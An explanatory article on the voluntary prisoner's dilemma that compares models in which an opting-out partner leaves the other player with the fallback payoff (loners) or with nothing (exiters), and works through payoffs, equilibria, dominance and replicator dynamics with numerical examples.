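# Exit Options and Loners in the Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma

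## Opting out of a prisoner's dilemma and what the partner is left with

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the voluntary, or optional, version, each player can also refuse to play and take a small, certain payoff. Game theorists and biologists use this version to study whether being able to opt out helps cooperation, since people can often decline to deal with someone they do not trust. Much of the answer depends on what a willing partner receives when the other player refuses.

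In the ordinary game, two cooperators each earn R, the reward, and two defectors each earn P, the punishment. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The order is T > R > P > S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the dilemma with two people who each own a cap and would prefer the other's. Each can hand the cap over or keep it. Suppose each person values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they exchange caps, each has 2 (R). If both keep their caps, each has 1 (P). If only one hands over a cap, that person has 0 (S) and the other has 3 (T). Keeping the cap is better whatever the other person does, by 3 to 2 or by 1 to 0, so two self-interested players both keep their caps and end with 1 each when they could have had 2. The game's name comes from a story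 with the same structure, in which each of two prisoners gains by confessing but both would do better if both kept silent.

Most of the models below use the weak prisoner's dilemma, which sets R = 1, T = b and P = S = 0, leaving only the temptation b to vary between 1 and 2. The upper limit keeps the joint payoff of two cooperators, which is 2, at least as high as the joint payoff of a defector and a cooperator, which is b. A cooperator who meets a defector earns 0, the same as a second defector would. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a player who switches alone neither gains nor loses. In the full game, switching alone to cooperation lowers that player's payoff by P − S, so results that depend on the tie may not hold when S is below P.

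### Two rules for a refusal

The opt-out payoff, σ, lies between the payoffs for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R). In the weak game that means 0 < σ < 1. A player who expects the partner to defect does best to opt out, since σ is greater than both P and S. A player who expects the partner to cooperate does best to play, since R and T are both greater than σ. This reasoning involves only the player's own payoffs and is the same in every model discussed here, but the models differ in what happens to the partner when a player opts out.

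Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, let players become loners. A loner earns σ, and so does anyone who meets a loner. Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, replaced loners with exiters. An exiter also earns σ, but a cooperator or defector who meets an exiter earns nothing. Each entry in the table is the payoff of the player whose move is on the left. Szabó and Hauert print the defector's row first, and Shen and colleagues write ε for the opt-out payoff, but here both matrices use the same order and the symbol σ.

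| Own move | Loner game: against C | against D | against L | Exiter game: against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 1 | 0 | **σ** | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| Defect (D) | b | 0 | **σ** | b | 0 | **0** |
| Opt out (L or E) | σ | σ | σ | σ | σ | σ |

The two games have the same payoffs in seven of the nine entries. The other two, in bold, are what a cooperator and a defector earn when their partner opts out. A player who opts out earns σ whatever the partner does, so two players who both opt out earn σ each in either game.

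We can write the two games as cases of a single matrix by adding one symbol, τ, for the partner's payoff. This is what a willing player earns when the other opts out.

| Own move | against C | against D | against a player who opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S | τ |
| Defect | T | P | τ |
| Opt out | σ | σ | σ |

Setting τ = σ gives the loner game and τ = 0 gives the exiter game. Some real cases require values in between.

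The loner rule gives both players the same fallback payoff when one refuses to play, because a prisoner's dilemma needs two players and the other is left without a game. In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025), a player who encounters a loner has to act as a loner as well. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, make the same assumption for groups, where a cooperator or defector who finds no one else willing to take part collects the loner's income. Under the exiter rule, the willing player gets neither the game nor the fallback payoff.

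The zero in the exiter's column means "nothing" only relative to the other payoffs, so we can subtract σ from every entry of both matrices without changing any comparison between moves. Opting out then yields 0, a willing player who meets a loner also gets 0, and a willing player who meets an exiter gets −σ. An exiter therefore deprives a willing partner of exactly the payoff the partner would have received by opting out too. *Exit options sustain altruistic punishment and decrease the second-order free-riders* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes exiters as spiteful punishers, since they harm cooperators and defectors alike. They do cause harm, but "spiteful" overstates it, because an exiter gives up nothing to inflict the harm and would receive the same payoff if the partner had not wanted to play.

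Optional games predate the terms "loner" and "exiter". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces them through work by Orbell and Dawes and by Batali and Kitcher in the 1990s. Loners had already appeared in public goods games, in which several people contribute to a common pool, when Szabó and Hauert introduced them to two-player games in 2002. The idea of exiters traces back to a 1990 proposal about China's people's communes by the economist Justin Yifu Lin. He proposed that the communes removed a check on free riding when they abolished the right to leave a collective, and that this helped bring on the famine of 1958 to 1962. Economists still dispute this. Shen and colleagues took the proposal as a reason to study exit in general and did not try to settle the history.

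### Deciding which rule fits

The choice of rule for a real situation depends on whether the willing partner has as much after the refusal as she would have had if she had refused too. If she does, τ = σ and the loner rule fits. If the refusal also takes away her fallback, τ is at or near zero and the exiter rule fits.

Shen and colleagues illustrate exiters with a joint research project. If both researchers do their share, they finish the work. If one free-rides, the project may still get done, with the effort unevenly split. But if one leaves for another project with a smaller, more immediate payoff, σ, the other has little hope of finishing and gets roughly nothing. She has spent months on work that needed two people and has missed any other project she might have joined at the start.

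Two shopkeepers consider a joint order from a wholesaler. Each already has a supplier who charges somewhat more. One shopkeeper declines before either has paid a deposit or cancelled a delivery. Both keep buying from their usual suppliers and earn what they earned before, so the partner's payoff is σ and the refuser is a loner. A firm that declines to join a business alliance, one of the human cases in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021), is a loner for the same reason, provided the other firm's ordinary business is intact and worth about as much.

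The same activity can fit either the loner rule or the exiter's matrix, often depending on whether the willing partner learns of the refusal while the fallback is still available. If the researcher had declined in the first week, before her colleague turned down other work, both would have had their second-best projects and the loner rule would have fitted. If one shopkeeper had pulled out after the other cancelled a regular delivery, the second would have had empty shelves and the exiter's matrix would have fitted.

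The farming example behind the exiter model is less clear-cut than the research project. A farmer who leaves a collective gives up the economies of scale but still has the yield of his own plot. This explains σ well but doesn't determine τ. If the farmer who stays can also go back to a plot of his own, he gets σ too, and the loner rule applies. The exiter rule applies only if something prevents him from going back, for instance if the sowing season has passed or the pooled tools and animals are gone.

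Some cases fit neither rule exactly. The abandoned researcher might save enough from the data for a minor paper, which would put τ somewhere between 0 and σ. A cancellation fee, paid by the person who leaves, raises τ and lowers the leaver's σ. A cooperator who has already put in effort may also come out of a broken arrangement worse off than a defector who has put in none. The two bold entries then need separate values instead of a single τ, but both published matrices assume they are equal.

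### Names that mislead

The terms "loner" and "exit" do not reliably show which payoffs a model uses. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) study players who may promise to cooperate before the game begins. They call the third move "exit", but they label it L, and their matrix pays σ to both players whenever either one exits, which is the loner rule. Their finding that players readily make the promise and then leave is therefore about loners. It is not directly comparable with the results of Shen and colleagues, even though both papers use the word "exit", because the two games are different.

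The papers also use symbols and terms differently. In Song and Han's model, ε is the cost of making a commitment and σ is the payoff for exiting, while in the model of Shen and colleagues, ε is the payoff for exiting. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses "opting out" to mean leaving one opponent in a repeated game to get another, and notes that Vanberg and Congleton called this "exit". What a player gains by leaving then depends on the next opponent, so there is no fixed σ.

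It is safer to classify a model by its payoff matrix than by its name. If a cooperator whose partner opts out earns the same as that partner, the model has loners. A zero payoff for the cooperator is not enough to show that the model has exiters instead. Orbell and Dawes set the opt-out payoff to zero for both players, so that playing is worthwhile only when it pays a positive amount. A willing player whose partner opts out therefore earns zero, as in the exiter matrix, but this is still a loner game, with σ = τ = 0 and P below zero.

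### From one meeting to a population

A payoff matrix describes a single meeting. To find out which behaviour spreads, modellers place the three types in a population and let them meet many times. The simplest choice is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. It has no neighbourhoods, and nobody chooses a partner. Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and players who opt out, with x + y + z = 1. A player then meets a cooperator with probability x, a defector with probability y and a player who opts out with probability z, so the expected payoff of each move is its row of the matrix weighted by those shares. In the weak game this gives:

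- Cooperators earn x + τz.
- Defectors earn bx + τz.
- Players who opt out earn σ.

The replicator equation turns payoffs into change. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, and shrinks when its payoff is below the average. For cooperators:

dx/dt = x × (payoff of cooperators − average payoff)

The equations for y and z have the same form. Biologists interpret the equation as reproduction, in which types with higher payoffs leave more offspring. It also describes imitation, in which people occasionally compare themselves with someone else and copy a strategy with a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference. Nobody in the model plans ahead. The equation assumes a population so large that chance has no effect, and a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero because there is no one to copy.

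Szabó and Hauert plot the course of a well-mixed population for b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3. Suppose that, with these values, most people are opting out, with x = 0.1, y = 0.1 and z = 0.8.

| Type | Share | Payoff with loners | Rate of change | Payoff with exiters | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 0.1 | 0.34 | +0.0027 | 0.10 | −0.0165 |
| Defectors | 0.1 | 0.39 | +0.0077 | 0.15 | −0.0115 |
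| Opting out | 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.0104 | 0.30 | +0.0280 |
| Population average | | 0.313 | | 0.265 | |

With loners, cooperators and defectors both become more common, because they still get 0.3 from eight meetings in ten, plus the payoff from an occasional meeting with a cooperator. If the same population has exiters instead of loners, both types decline because they get nothing from those eight meetings.

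Defectors earn 0.05 more than cooperators in both games. The term τz appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the difference is (b − 1)x for any τ. The partner's payoff therefore has no direct effect on how defecting compares with cooperating, but it does affect how each compares with staying out.

At these shares, cooperators increase only if τ is above about 0.26, so cooperation still shrinks when τ = 0.2 and a partner recovers two thirds of the fallback. A willing player earns σz more with loners than with exiters, so the difference also depends on how many people opt out. It is 0.24 here, would be 0.03 if only one person in ten opted out, and is zero when everyone plays.

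## Comparing payoffs and finding the equilibria of the one-shot game

The table below takes the expected payoffs in the weak game and fills in the value of τ for each rule.

| Own move | Either rule | Loners (τ = σ) | Exiters (τ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | x + τz | x + σz | x |
| Defect | bx + τz | bx + σz | bx |
| Opt out | σ | σ | σ |

The same formulas apply to two people who meet once, where x, y and z are the probabilities one player assigns to the partner cooperating, defecting or opting out.

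The thresholds, examples and equilibria below are calculated from the matrices of Szabó and Hauert and of Shen and colleagues, and any result taken from a paper is attributed to it by name. The exiter column also agrees with the formulas in Shen and colleagues' 2023 model with punishers, where the expected payoffs reduce to these three when nobody punishes.

### Cooperating or defecting

A defector earns (b − 1)x more than a cooperator under both rules, because the τz term cancels. In the full game, the defector's advantage is (T − R)x + (P − S)y, which also does not depend on τ. In the example of the exchanged caps, T − R and P − S are both 1, so the advantage is x + y, the probability of meeting someone who plays.

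The cancellation also occurs in groups. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a public goods game with one parameter for what a non-participant earns and another for what each non-participant adds to or takes from the common pool. The second parameter changes the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in the same group equally, so it cancels when those payoffs are compared. The number of non-participants still matters because it determines how many people share the pool.

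Refusals separate cooperators from defectors if the players refusing can tell them apart. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2026), some players pay to inspect a partner and leave only if the partner is a defector. A cooperator who meets a cooperative inspector earns 1, while a defector who meets one earns nothing. In the basic game nobody has that information, so a player who opts out does so against everyone.

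### Playing or opting out

The partner's payoff does affect whether playing is better than opting out. Cooperating is better when x + τz > σ.

With loners, this condition is x + σz > σ, or x > σ(1 − z). Since 1 − z is x + y, dividing by it gives x/(x + y) > σ. The left side is f, the cooperators' share among those who play. With exiters, τ is zero and the condition is simply x > σ. **Cooperating therefore beats opting out when f exceeds σ with loners, but only when x exceeds σ with exiters.**

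The difference arises because a cooperator who meets a loner gets σ, the same payoff as opting out. Such meetings don't affect whether she does better by cooperating or opting out, which depends only on how cooperative the willing players are. A cooperator who meets an exiter gets σ less than she would have by opting out. She has to make up that loss in her other meetings, so the share of cooperators in the whole population matters.

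Defecting beats opting out when f > σ/b with loners, or when x > σ/b with exiters. This threshold is lower than the one for cooperating. With b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 for defecting and 0.3 for cooperating.

Suppose x = 0.15, y = 0.05 and z = 0.80. Three quarters of the willing players cooperate, so f = 0.75, but cooperators are only 15% of the population.

| Own move | With loners | With exiters |
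|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defect | 1.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.465 | 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225 |
| Opt out | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Opting out is the worst of the three moves with loners and the best with exiters. Defectors' payoff is 0.075 higher than cooperators' in both columns.

The next table keeps f at 0.75 and lets more people play. Opting out pays 0.30 throughout.

| Share opting out | Cooperate, loners | Defect, loners | Cooperate, exiters | Defect, exiters |
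|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.465 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.70 | 0.435 | 0.5475 | 0.225 | 0.3375 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.795 | 0.45 | 0.675 |

With loners, cooperating and defecting both beat opting out in every row. With exiters, neither does when 80% of the population opts out, only defecting does at 70%, and both do at 40%. Because x cannot exceed 1 − z, cooperating can't beat exiting once more than 70% of the population exits, even if everyone else cooperates.

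The loner rule does not guarantee that cooperating is worthwhile. If we swap the shares of cooperators and defectors in the first example, so that x = 0.05 and y = 0.15, f falls to 0.25. A cooperator among loners then earns 0.29, slightly less than a loner, while a defector earns 0.315.

For values of τ between those set by the two rules, the general condition applies. In the first example it is 0.15 + 0.80τ > 0.30, so cooperating beats opting out if τ is above 0.1875, that is, if an abandoned partner receives more than five eighths of the fallback payoff.

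### Equilibria for two rational players

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. To find one, we first list the best reply to each move, using b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3.

| Partner's move | Best reply with loners | Best reply with exiters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect, for 1.5 | Defect, for 1.5 |
| Defect | Opt out, for 0.3 | Opt out, for 0.3 |
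| Opt out | Any move, for 0.3 | Opt out, for 0.3 |

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium under either rule because either player would rather defect. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game but not of this one, because either player can now leave and earn 0.3 instead of 0.

In the exiter game this leaves mutual exit, which is a strict equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperating or defecting lowers their payoff from 0.3 to 0.

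Mutual exit is also the only equilibrium, even if players can randomise. Suppose one player cooperates with some positive probability. The other then earns more by defecting than by cooperating, and so never cooperates. But against a partner who never cooperates, cooperating earns 0 and exiting earns σ, so the first player would do better to exit than to cooperate. Neither player therefore cooperates in equilibrium. Defecting then also earns 0, so both players exit.

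Mutual opting out is an equilibrium of the loner game too, but it is not strict, because a player facing a loner gets σ whatever she does. It is also an equilibrium for one player to defect and the other to opt out, since the defector gets σ whatever she does and the loner would get 0 by playing.

The player who faces a loner can cooperate occasionally, as long as she does so in no more than σ/b, or 20%, of the times she plays. If she cooperates more often, the loner would do better to opt in and defect. In every equilibrium of the loner game, at least one player is certain to opt out, so no prisoner's dilemma takes place and both players earn σ.

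Two rational players therefore earn 0.3 each under either rule, which is more than the 0 from mutual defection but well short of the 1 from mutual cooperation. The rules differ in how strongly they discourage players from deviating from the equilibrium.

Suppose a partner who means to opt out makes a mistake 2% of the time, and is then equally likely to cooperate or defect. With loners, cooperating earns 0.304 and defecting earns 0.309, both slightly more than the 0.30 from opting out. With exiters, cooperating earns only 0.01 and defecting 0.015, while opting out still earns 0.30. Occasional mistakes can therefore make it worth returning to the game with loners, but they barely reduce the advantage of exiting.

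The same difference appears when cooperators try to return to a population in which everyone opts out. Szabó and Hauert note that at least two cooperators are needed among loners, since a single cooperator has no one to cooperate with. In a population of 100 with two cooperators and 98 loners, each cooperator averages about 0.307 over meetings with everyone else, just above the loners' 0.30. With 98 exiters instead, each cooperator averages about 0.01. Cooperators would earn more than exiters only if there were at least 31 of them.

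Loners are the borderline case, where τ = σ. If τ is even slightly below σ, mutual opting out is a strict equilibrium and the only one, though a player who deviates from it loses only σ − τ. If a cancellation fee raises τ above σ, each player would rather have the other opt out. Mutual opting out is then no longer an equilibrium, but it is still an equilibrium for one player to defect while the other opts out.

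These conclusions also hold without the weak game's tie between P and S. Song and Han's loner game uses the full order T > R > σ > P > S, and defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator and opting out is still the best reply to a defector.

### Eliminating dominated moves

We can also solve the game by removing moves that a rational player would have no reason to choose. One move strictly dominates another if it earns more against every move by the partner. It weakly dominates the other if it never earns less and earns more against at least one of the partner's moves.

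In the exiter game, defecting only weakly dominates cooperating, because it earns more against a cooperator but the same against a defector or an exiter. Exiting doesn't dominate cooperating either, because it earns less against a cooperator, but a mixture of defecting and exiting strictly dominates it. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a simple example of this kind of dominance in *Strictly Dominated Strategies & Iterative Removal*. One move always earns 1, while two others earn 3 and 0 against one of the opponent's moves and 0 and 4 against the other. An even mixture of those two averages 1.5 or 2, so it strictly dominates the move that earns 1.

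Here, defecting 80% of the time and exiting 20% of the time works:

| Own choice | Against C | Against D | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect 80%, exit 20% | 1.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The mixture has a higher payoff than cooperation in every column, so cooperation is strictly dominated. Any mixture that defects with probability greater than 7/12 but less than 1 also strictly dominates cooperation.

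Cooperating is never a best choice, whatever a player believes about her partner. If she thinks the partner might cooperate, defecting is better, and if she is sure the partner won't, exiting is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that theorists disagree about whether mixed strategies represent people who really randomise, but this argument doesn't require anyone to randomise.

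Once cooperation has been eliminated, exiting strictly dominates defecting, since exiting earns 0.3 against both remaining moves and defecting earns 0. Only mutual exit is left. Lecture notes from Columbia University call a game "dominance solvable" when repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated moves leaves a single outcome, as it does here. The notes justify the procedure by common knowledge of rationality, which means that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They warn that this is a strong assumption.

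The exiter game requires much weaker assumptions. Each player must be rational and believe that the other is too. Neither has to be certain that the other is rational, because exiting has a higher expected payoff than defecting whenever the chance that the partner cooperates is below 20%.

Strict elimination removes nothing from the loner game. All three moves earn σ against a loner, so no move or mixture can be better against everything. We have to use weak dominance:

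| Step | Exiter game | Loner game |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cooperation | Strict, by a mixture of defecting and exiting | **Weak**, by defecting, which ties against D and L |
| Remove defection | Strict, by exiting | **Weak**, by opting out, which ties against L |
| What remains | Mutual exit | Mutual opting out, if both players' moves go at each step |

The condition in the last cell matters because weak elimination can give different answers in different orders. Suppose we first remove cooperation for Ann only. Opting out now weakly dominates Bob's other two moves, so we remove those. Ann then earns σ whether she defects or opts out, so neither move dominates the other and the procedure stops with two outcomes instead of one. Anyone checking a published analysis of a loner game should therefore look at which kind of dominance it uses and in what order it removes moves.

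### Whether exiters are spiteful

Shen and colleagues base their label "spiteful punishers" on the harm that exiters do. Biologists usually also require that spiteful behaviour harm the actor. *How to make an inclusive-fitness model* classes behaviour as selfish if it benefits the actor and harms others, and as spiteful if it harms both. Kurokawa (2024), in *Persistence in repeated games encourages the evolution of spite*, likewise treats spite as harmful to the actor.

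Whether exiting lowers a player's payoff depends on what she would have done otherwise and whom she meets. The table uses the same values of b and σ as before.

| She exits instead of | Partner | Change in her payoff | Change in the partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | Cooperator | −0.7 | −1 |
| Cooperating | Defector | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Defecting | Cooperator | −1.2 | 0 |
| Defecting | Defector | +0.3 | 0 |

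Only the first row has the payoffs of spite, with both players worse off. The second row has the payoffs of selfishness, with the exiter better off and the partner worse off. In the last two rows, exit harms the partner no more than defection does, because in the weak game a defector also leaves the partner with 0. "Punisher" is therefore an odd name for an exiter in that game.

A player who opts out does not know which partner she will meet, so the average matters more than any single row. In the population with 80% exiters, a player who exits instead of cooperating gains 0.15 on average and her partners lose 0.225, so exiting is selfish. With 40% exiters and f still at 0.75, the same change lowers her payoff by 0.15 and her partners' by 0.675, which fits the definition of spite. Exiting has the payoffs of spite only when cooperating would have given her a higher payoff, so a player who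 wants a higher payoff would not exit there.

Harm can also benefit the individual who causes it by weakening competitors, and biologists have sometimes mistaken this for spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, modelled an actor who harms some individuals and so helps the rest by reducing the competition they face. They found that spite can evolve only if the actor directs the harm at individuals less closely related to her than those she spares. If she harms at random, there is no such difference in relatedness, and the behaviour spreads only if it benefits her directly.

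Exiters treat everyone alike and the basic models contain no relatives, so by this argument exiting could spread only as a selfish behaviour. However, Patel and colleagues measure surviving offspring, for which a game payoff is at best a proxy. The benefit from weakened competition is also largest in small populations and vanishes in the infinitely large population that the replicator equation assumes, where the exiter gains only σ.

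Psychologists use the word "spite" differently. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish spite, in which harm is the aim, from punishment, which uses harm to change someone's later behaviour. In their experiment, participants could give up one point to take three from an anonymous partner. Exiters have no comparable choice. They leave to avoid exploitation and collect σ, and the partner's loss is a side effect. Exit does not work as punishment either, because the partner in a one-shot game has no later meeting in which to behave better.

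"Selfish" is the better word when exiting raises the player's own payoff, and "negative externality" describes the partner's loss without implying a motive. "Spiteful" would fit if the player could also leave as a loner. For example, a shopkeeper who has decided against a joint order could tell her partner before he cancels his regular delivery. If she waits until he has cancelled and earns the same, she harms him for no material gain. If she gives up some profit to wait, she is spiteful in the biologists' sense, and if she does it to hurt him, she is also spiteful in the psychologists' sense.

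## Following a large mixed population over time

Two rational players opt out under either rule, but a population of imitators can start from any mix of behaviours. The replicator equation describes how that mix changes. The population can settle only at a rest point, a mix at which no behaviour's share changes, and it will stay there only if small disturbances die out. The analysis therefore consists of finding the rest points and testing whether small disturbances die out at each one.

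The second step is easy when everyone in the population uses the same strategy. Suppose everyone defects and a few exiters appear. They earn σ while the average payoff is still close to 0, so their share grows exponentially at a rate of about σ. In general, a rare newcomer's growth rate is its payoff against the residents minus the residents' payoff against each other.

These growth rates are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix that shows how each share's rate of change responds to a small change in each share. With three strategies there are two eigenvalues, because the shares sum to one. If both are negative, small disturbances die out and the rest point is stable. If either is positive, the rest point is unstable. If neither is positive but at least one is zero, the linear approximation doesn't determine stability, and we have to look at the smaller terms it drops.

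### Four rest points with exiters

In the supplement to *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen and colleagues find four rest points and determine the stability of each from the determinant and trace of its Jacobian, which are the product and sum of the two eigenvalues. The table gives the eigenvalues, with numerical values for b = 1.5 and σ = 0.3.

| Rest point | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Result |
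|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | Defectors: b − 1 = 0.5 | Exiters: σ − 1 = −0.7 | Unstable |
| All defect | Cooperators: 0 | Exiters: σ = 0.3 | Unstable |
| All exit | Cooperators: −σ = −0.3 | Defectors: −σ = −0.3 | Stable |
| Cooperators σ, exiters 1 − σ | Along the line between all-cooperate and all-exit: σ(1 − σ) = 0.21 | Defectors: (b − 1)σ = 0.15 | Unstable |

All-defect is unstable for any positive σ because defectors earn nothing from each other, while an exiter always earns σ. A smaller σ only slows the exiters' spread. In the full prisoner's dilemma, the exiters' growth rate is σ − P, so they spread only if σ exceeds P, which the definition of the opt-out payoff already requires.

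The zero eigenvalue at all-defect comes from the tie between P and S in the weak game. It doesn't affect the result here, since the exiters' positive eigenvalue is enough to make all-defect unstable. It does matter in the 2026 model by Shen and colleagues, in which players pay to inspect their partners. When inspection costs more than exit pays, all-defect has no positive eigenvalue, so they examine the squared terms to determine stability. A small share x of cooperators among defectors changes at a rate of about −(b − 1)x², so the cooperators die out, but more slowly as they become rarer.

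All-exit is the only stable rest point. A lone cooperator or defector finds nobody to play with and earns 0 where everyone else earns σ. Both types shrink at the rate σ, which with σ = 0.3 means that their share falls tenfold in about 8 units of time. (The replicator equation's time units have no fixed length, so only comparisons between such figures mean anything.)

The population reaches all-exit from every mix that contains all three types, however far away it starts. For example, when x = 0.5, y = 0.1 and z = 0.4, cooperators earn 0.5, defectors 0.75 and exiters 0.3, against an average of 0.445, so at first both cooperators and defectors become more common. But defectors always earn (b − 1)x more than cooperators, so f, the cooperators' share among those who play, can only fall. If f falls close to zero, playing pays almost nothing and people leave. It can stop falling at a higher value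 only if so few people play that defectors have almost no cooperators to exploit. Participation goes to zero in both cases.

*Cooperation in costly-access environments* (2022) reaches the same result with a different description of the game. Players pay a fee to enter a prisoner's dilemma, and a willing player whose partner abstains gets nothing in return for the fee. This has the same structure as the exiter matrix with σ subtracted from every entry. Abstention is the only attractor in a well-mixed population. The underlying game is a donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the partner a larger benefit, so P is above S and the result does not depend on the tie between P and S in the weak game.

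### Three rest points with loners

Two rest points have the same eigenvalues with loners as with exiters. The eigenvalues at all-cooperate are 0.5 for defectors and −0.7 for loners, and those at all-defect are 0 for cooperators and 0.3 for loners, so both points are still unstable. Unlike exiters, loners have no rest point in which they mix with cooperators alone, because a cooperator who meets only cooperators and loners always averages more than σ.

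In the all-loner state, a rare cooperator or defector earns σ from almost every meeting, just as the loners do. Both eigenvalues are therefore σ − σ = 0, and the linear test is inconclusive.

The squared terms do. When x and y are both small, the replicator equation reduces to

dx/dt ≈ x[(1 − σ)x − σy]

dy/dt ≈ y[(b − σ)x − σy]

With the usual numbers, the brackets are 0.7x − 0.3y for cooperators and 1.2x − 0.3y for defectors. Cooperators spread if they make up more than 30% of the few who play, and defectors spread if cooperators make up more than 20%. These are the thresholds f > σ and f > σ/b from the comparison of payoffs. When a few players enter an all-loner population, their share of cooperators therefore determines whether the population moves away from all-loner or returns to it.

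Each rate is now a product of two small numbers, so everything near all-loner happens slowly. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, makes this point about the loner models that preceded his own: a rare cooperator's proportional growth rate at all-loner is zero, not positive, although cooperators do increase from any positive share if there are no defectors. The exact equations show how much slower it is:

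| Change | Time with loners | Time with exiters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators rise from 1% to 10%, with no defectors | 132 | They die out instead |
| Defectors fall from 1% to 0.1%, with no cooperators | About 3,000 | About 8 |

By comparison, loners need only about 8 units to rise from 1% to 10% of a population of defectors.

### The share of cooperators needed to displace players who opt out

We can cover both rules, and the cases between them, by leaving τ free and assuming for the moment that there are no defectors. Cooperators then make up a share x of the population and players who opt out make up 1 − x. A cooperator earns x + τ(1 − x) and a player who opts out earns σ. Setting the two equal gives

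x + τ(1 − x) = σ

x(1 − τ) = σ − τ

**x\* = (σ − τ)/(1 − τ)**

Above x\*, cooperators earn more than σ and take over, while below it they earn less and disappear. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give a general formula for the rest point between any two strategies, which produces the same expression for x\*. They call this pattern bistability, meaning that each strategy does best once it is common enough. Bistability requires mutual cooperation to yield more than opting out (1 > σ) and opting out to yield more than being left without a partner (σ > τ). Loners don't meet the second condition because their two payoffs are equal (σ = τ), so the threshold is zero.

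For σ = 0.3:

| Partner's payoff τ | What happens to a willing partner | Threshold x\* | Growth rate of a rare cooperator, τ − σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | She keeps the whole fallback (loner rule) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | She keeps half of it | About 0.18 | −0.15 |
| 0 | She gets nothing (exiter rule) | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.3 | She also loses 0.3 that she had put in | About 0.46 | −0.60 |

The last row might describe the shopkeeper who has cancelled her regular delivery and paid a deposit on the joint order. The threshold rises less steeply as τ falls, because a larger share of cooperators means fewer refusals. Even at τ = −0.3 the threshold is below one half, so without defectors, more of the possible starting mixes lead to full cooperation than to full exit. It would exceed one half only if τ fell below −0.4.

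Small departures from the loner rule have small effects. With τ = 0.29, all-opt-out is stable by the eigenvalue test, but it can withstand disturbances only up to about 1.4%. A modeller who reports that non-participation is stable should therefore also report how large a disturbance it can withstand.

If a cancellation fee raises τ above σ, rare cooperators and rare defectors both grow, so a population in which everyone opts out is unstable. Cooperation still doesn't last, because defectors out-earn cooperators and f falls towards zero. The population approaches a mixture of defectors and people who opt out. Those who opt out make up σ/τ of the mixture, the share at which a defector's income from fees, τz, equals σ.

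The threshold x\* is calculated for a population without defectors. If defectors appear, they limit how long cooperators can keep their gains. Once cooperators have replaced nearly everyone who opted out, defectors grow at the rate b − 1 under either rule.

### A burst of cooperation among loners

Suppose 1% of a population of loners start to play, and 99% of those who play cooperate. Cooperators meet each other occasionally and earn slightly more than the loner's payoff σ, so more people copy them. As cooperators become common, defectors exploit them and spread faster. Eventually most players are defectors who meet mainly other defectors, so loners again earn the most.

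To follow this exactly, replace the three shares by f and p = x + y, the share of people who play. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, used a similar change of variables for groups. For pairs in the weak game with loners, the replicator equation becomes

df/dt = −(b − 1) f²(1 − f) p

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)[bf − (b − 1)f² − σ]

The bracket in the second line is what players earn on average from one another, minus σ. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves p on one side and f on the other:

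(b − 1) dp/[p(1 − p)] = −[bf − (b − 1)f² − σ] df/[f²(1 − f)]

The fraction on the right splits into (b − σ)/f − σ/f² + (1 − σ)/(1 − f). Integrating both sides gives a quantity that keeps the same value throughout a population's course:

(b − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)) + (b − σ) ln f − (1 − σ) ln(1 − f) + σ/f = constant

We can check that the constant doesn't change using the population from the first worked example, with x = 0.1, y = 0.1 and z = 0.8. In that population, p = 0.2 and is rising at 0.0104, while f = 0.5 and is falling at 0.0125. The first term of the constant therefore rises at 0.5 × 0.0104/0.16 = 0.0325. The other three terms together change by 2.6 for each unit of f, so they fall at 2.6 × 0.0125 = 0.0325, and the sum stays the same.

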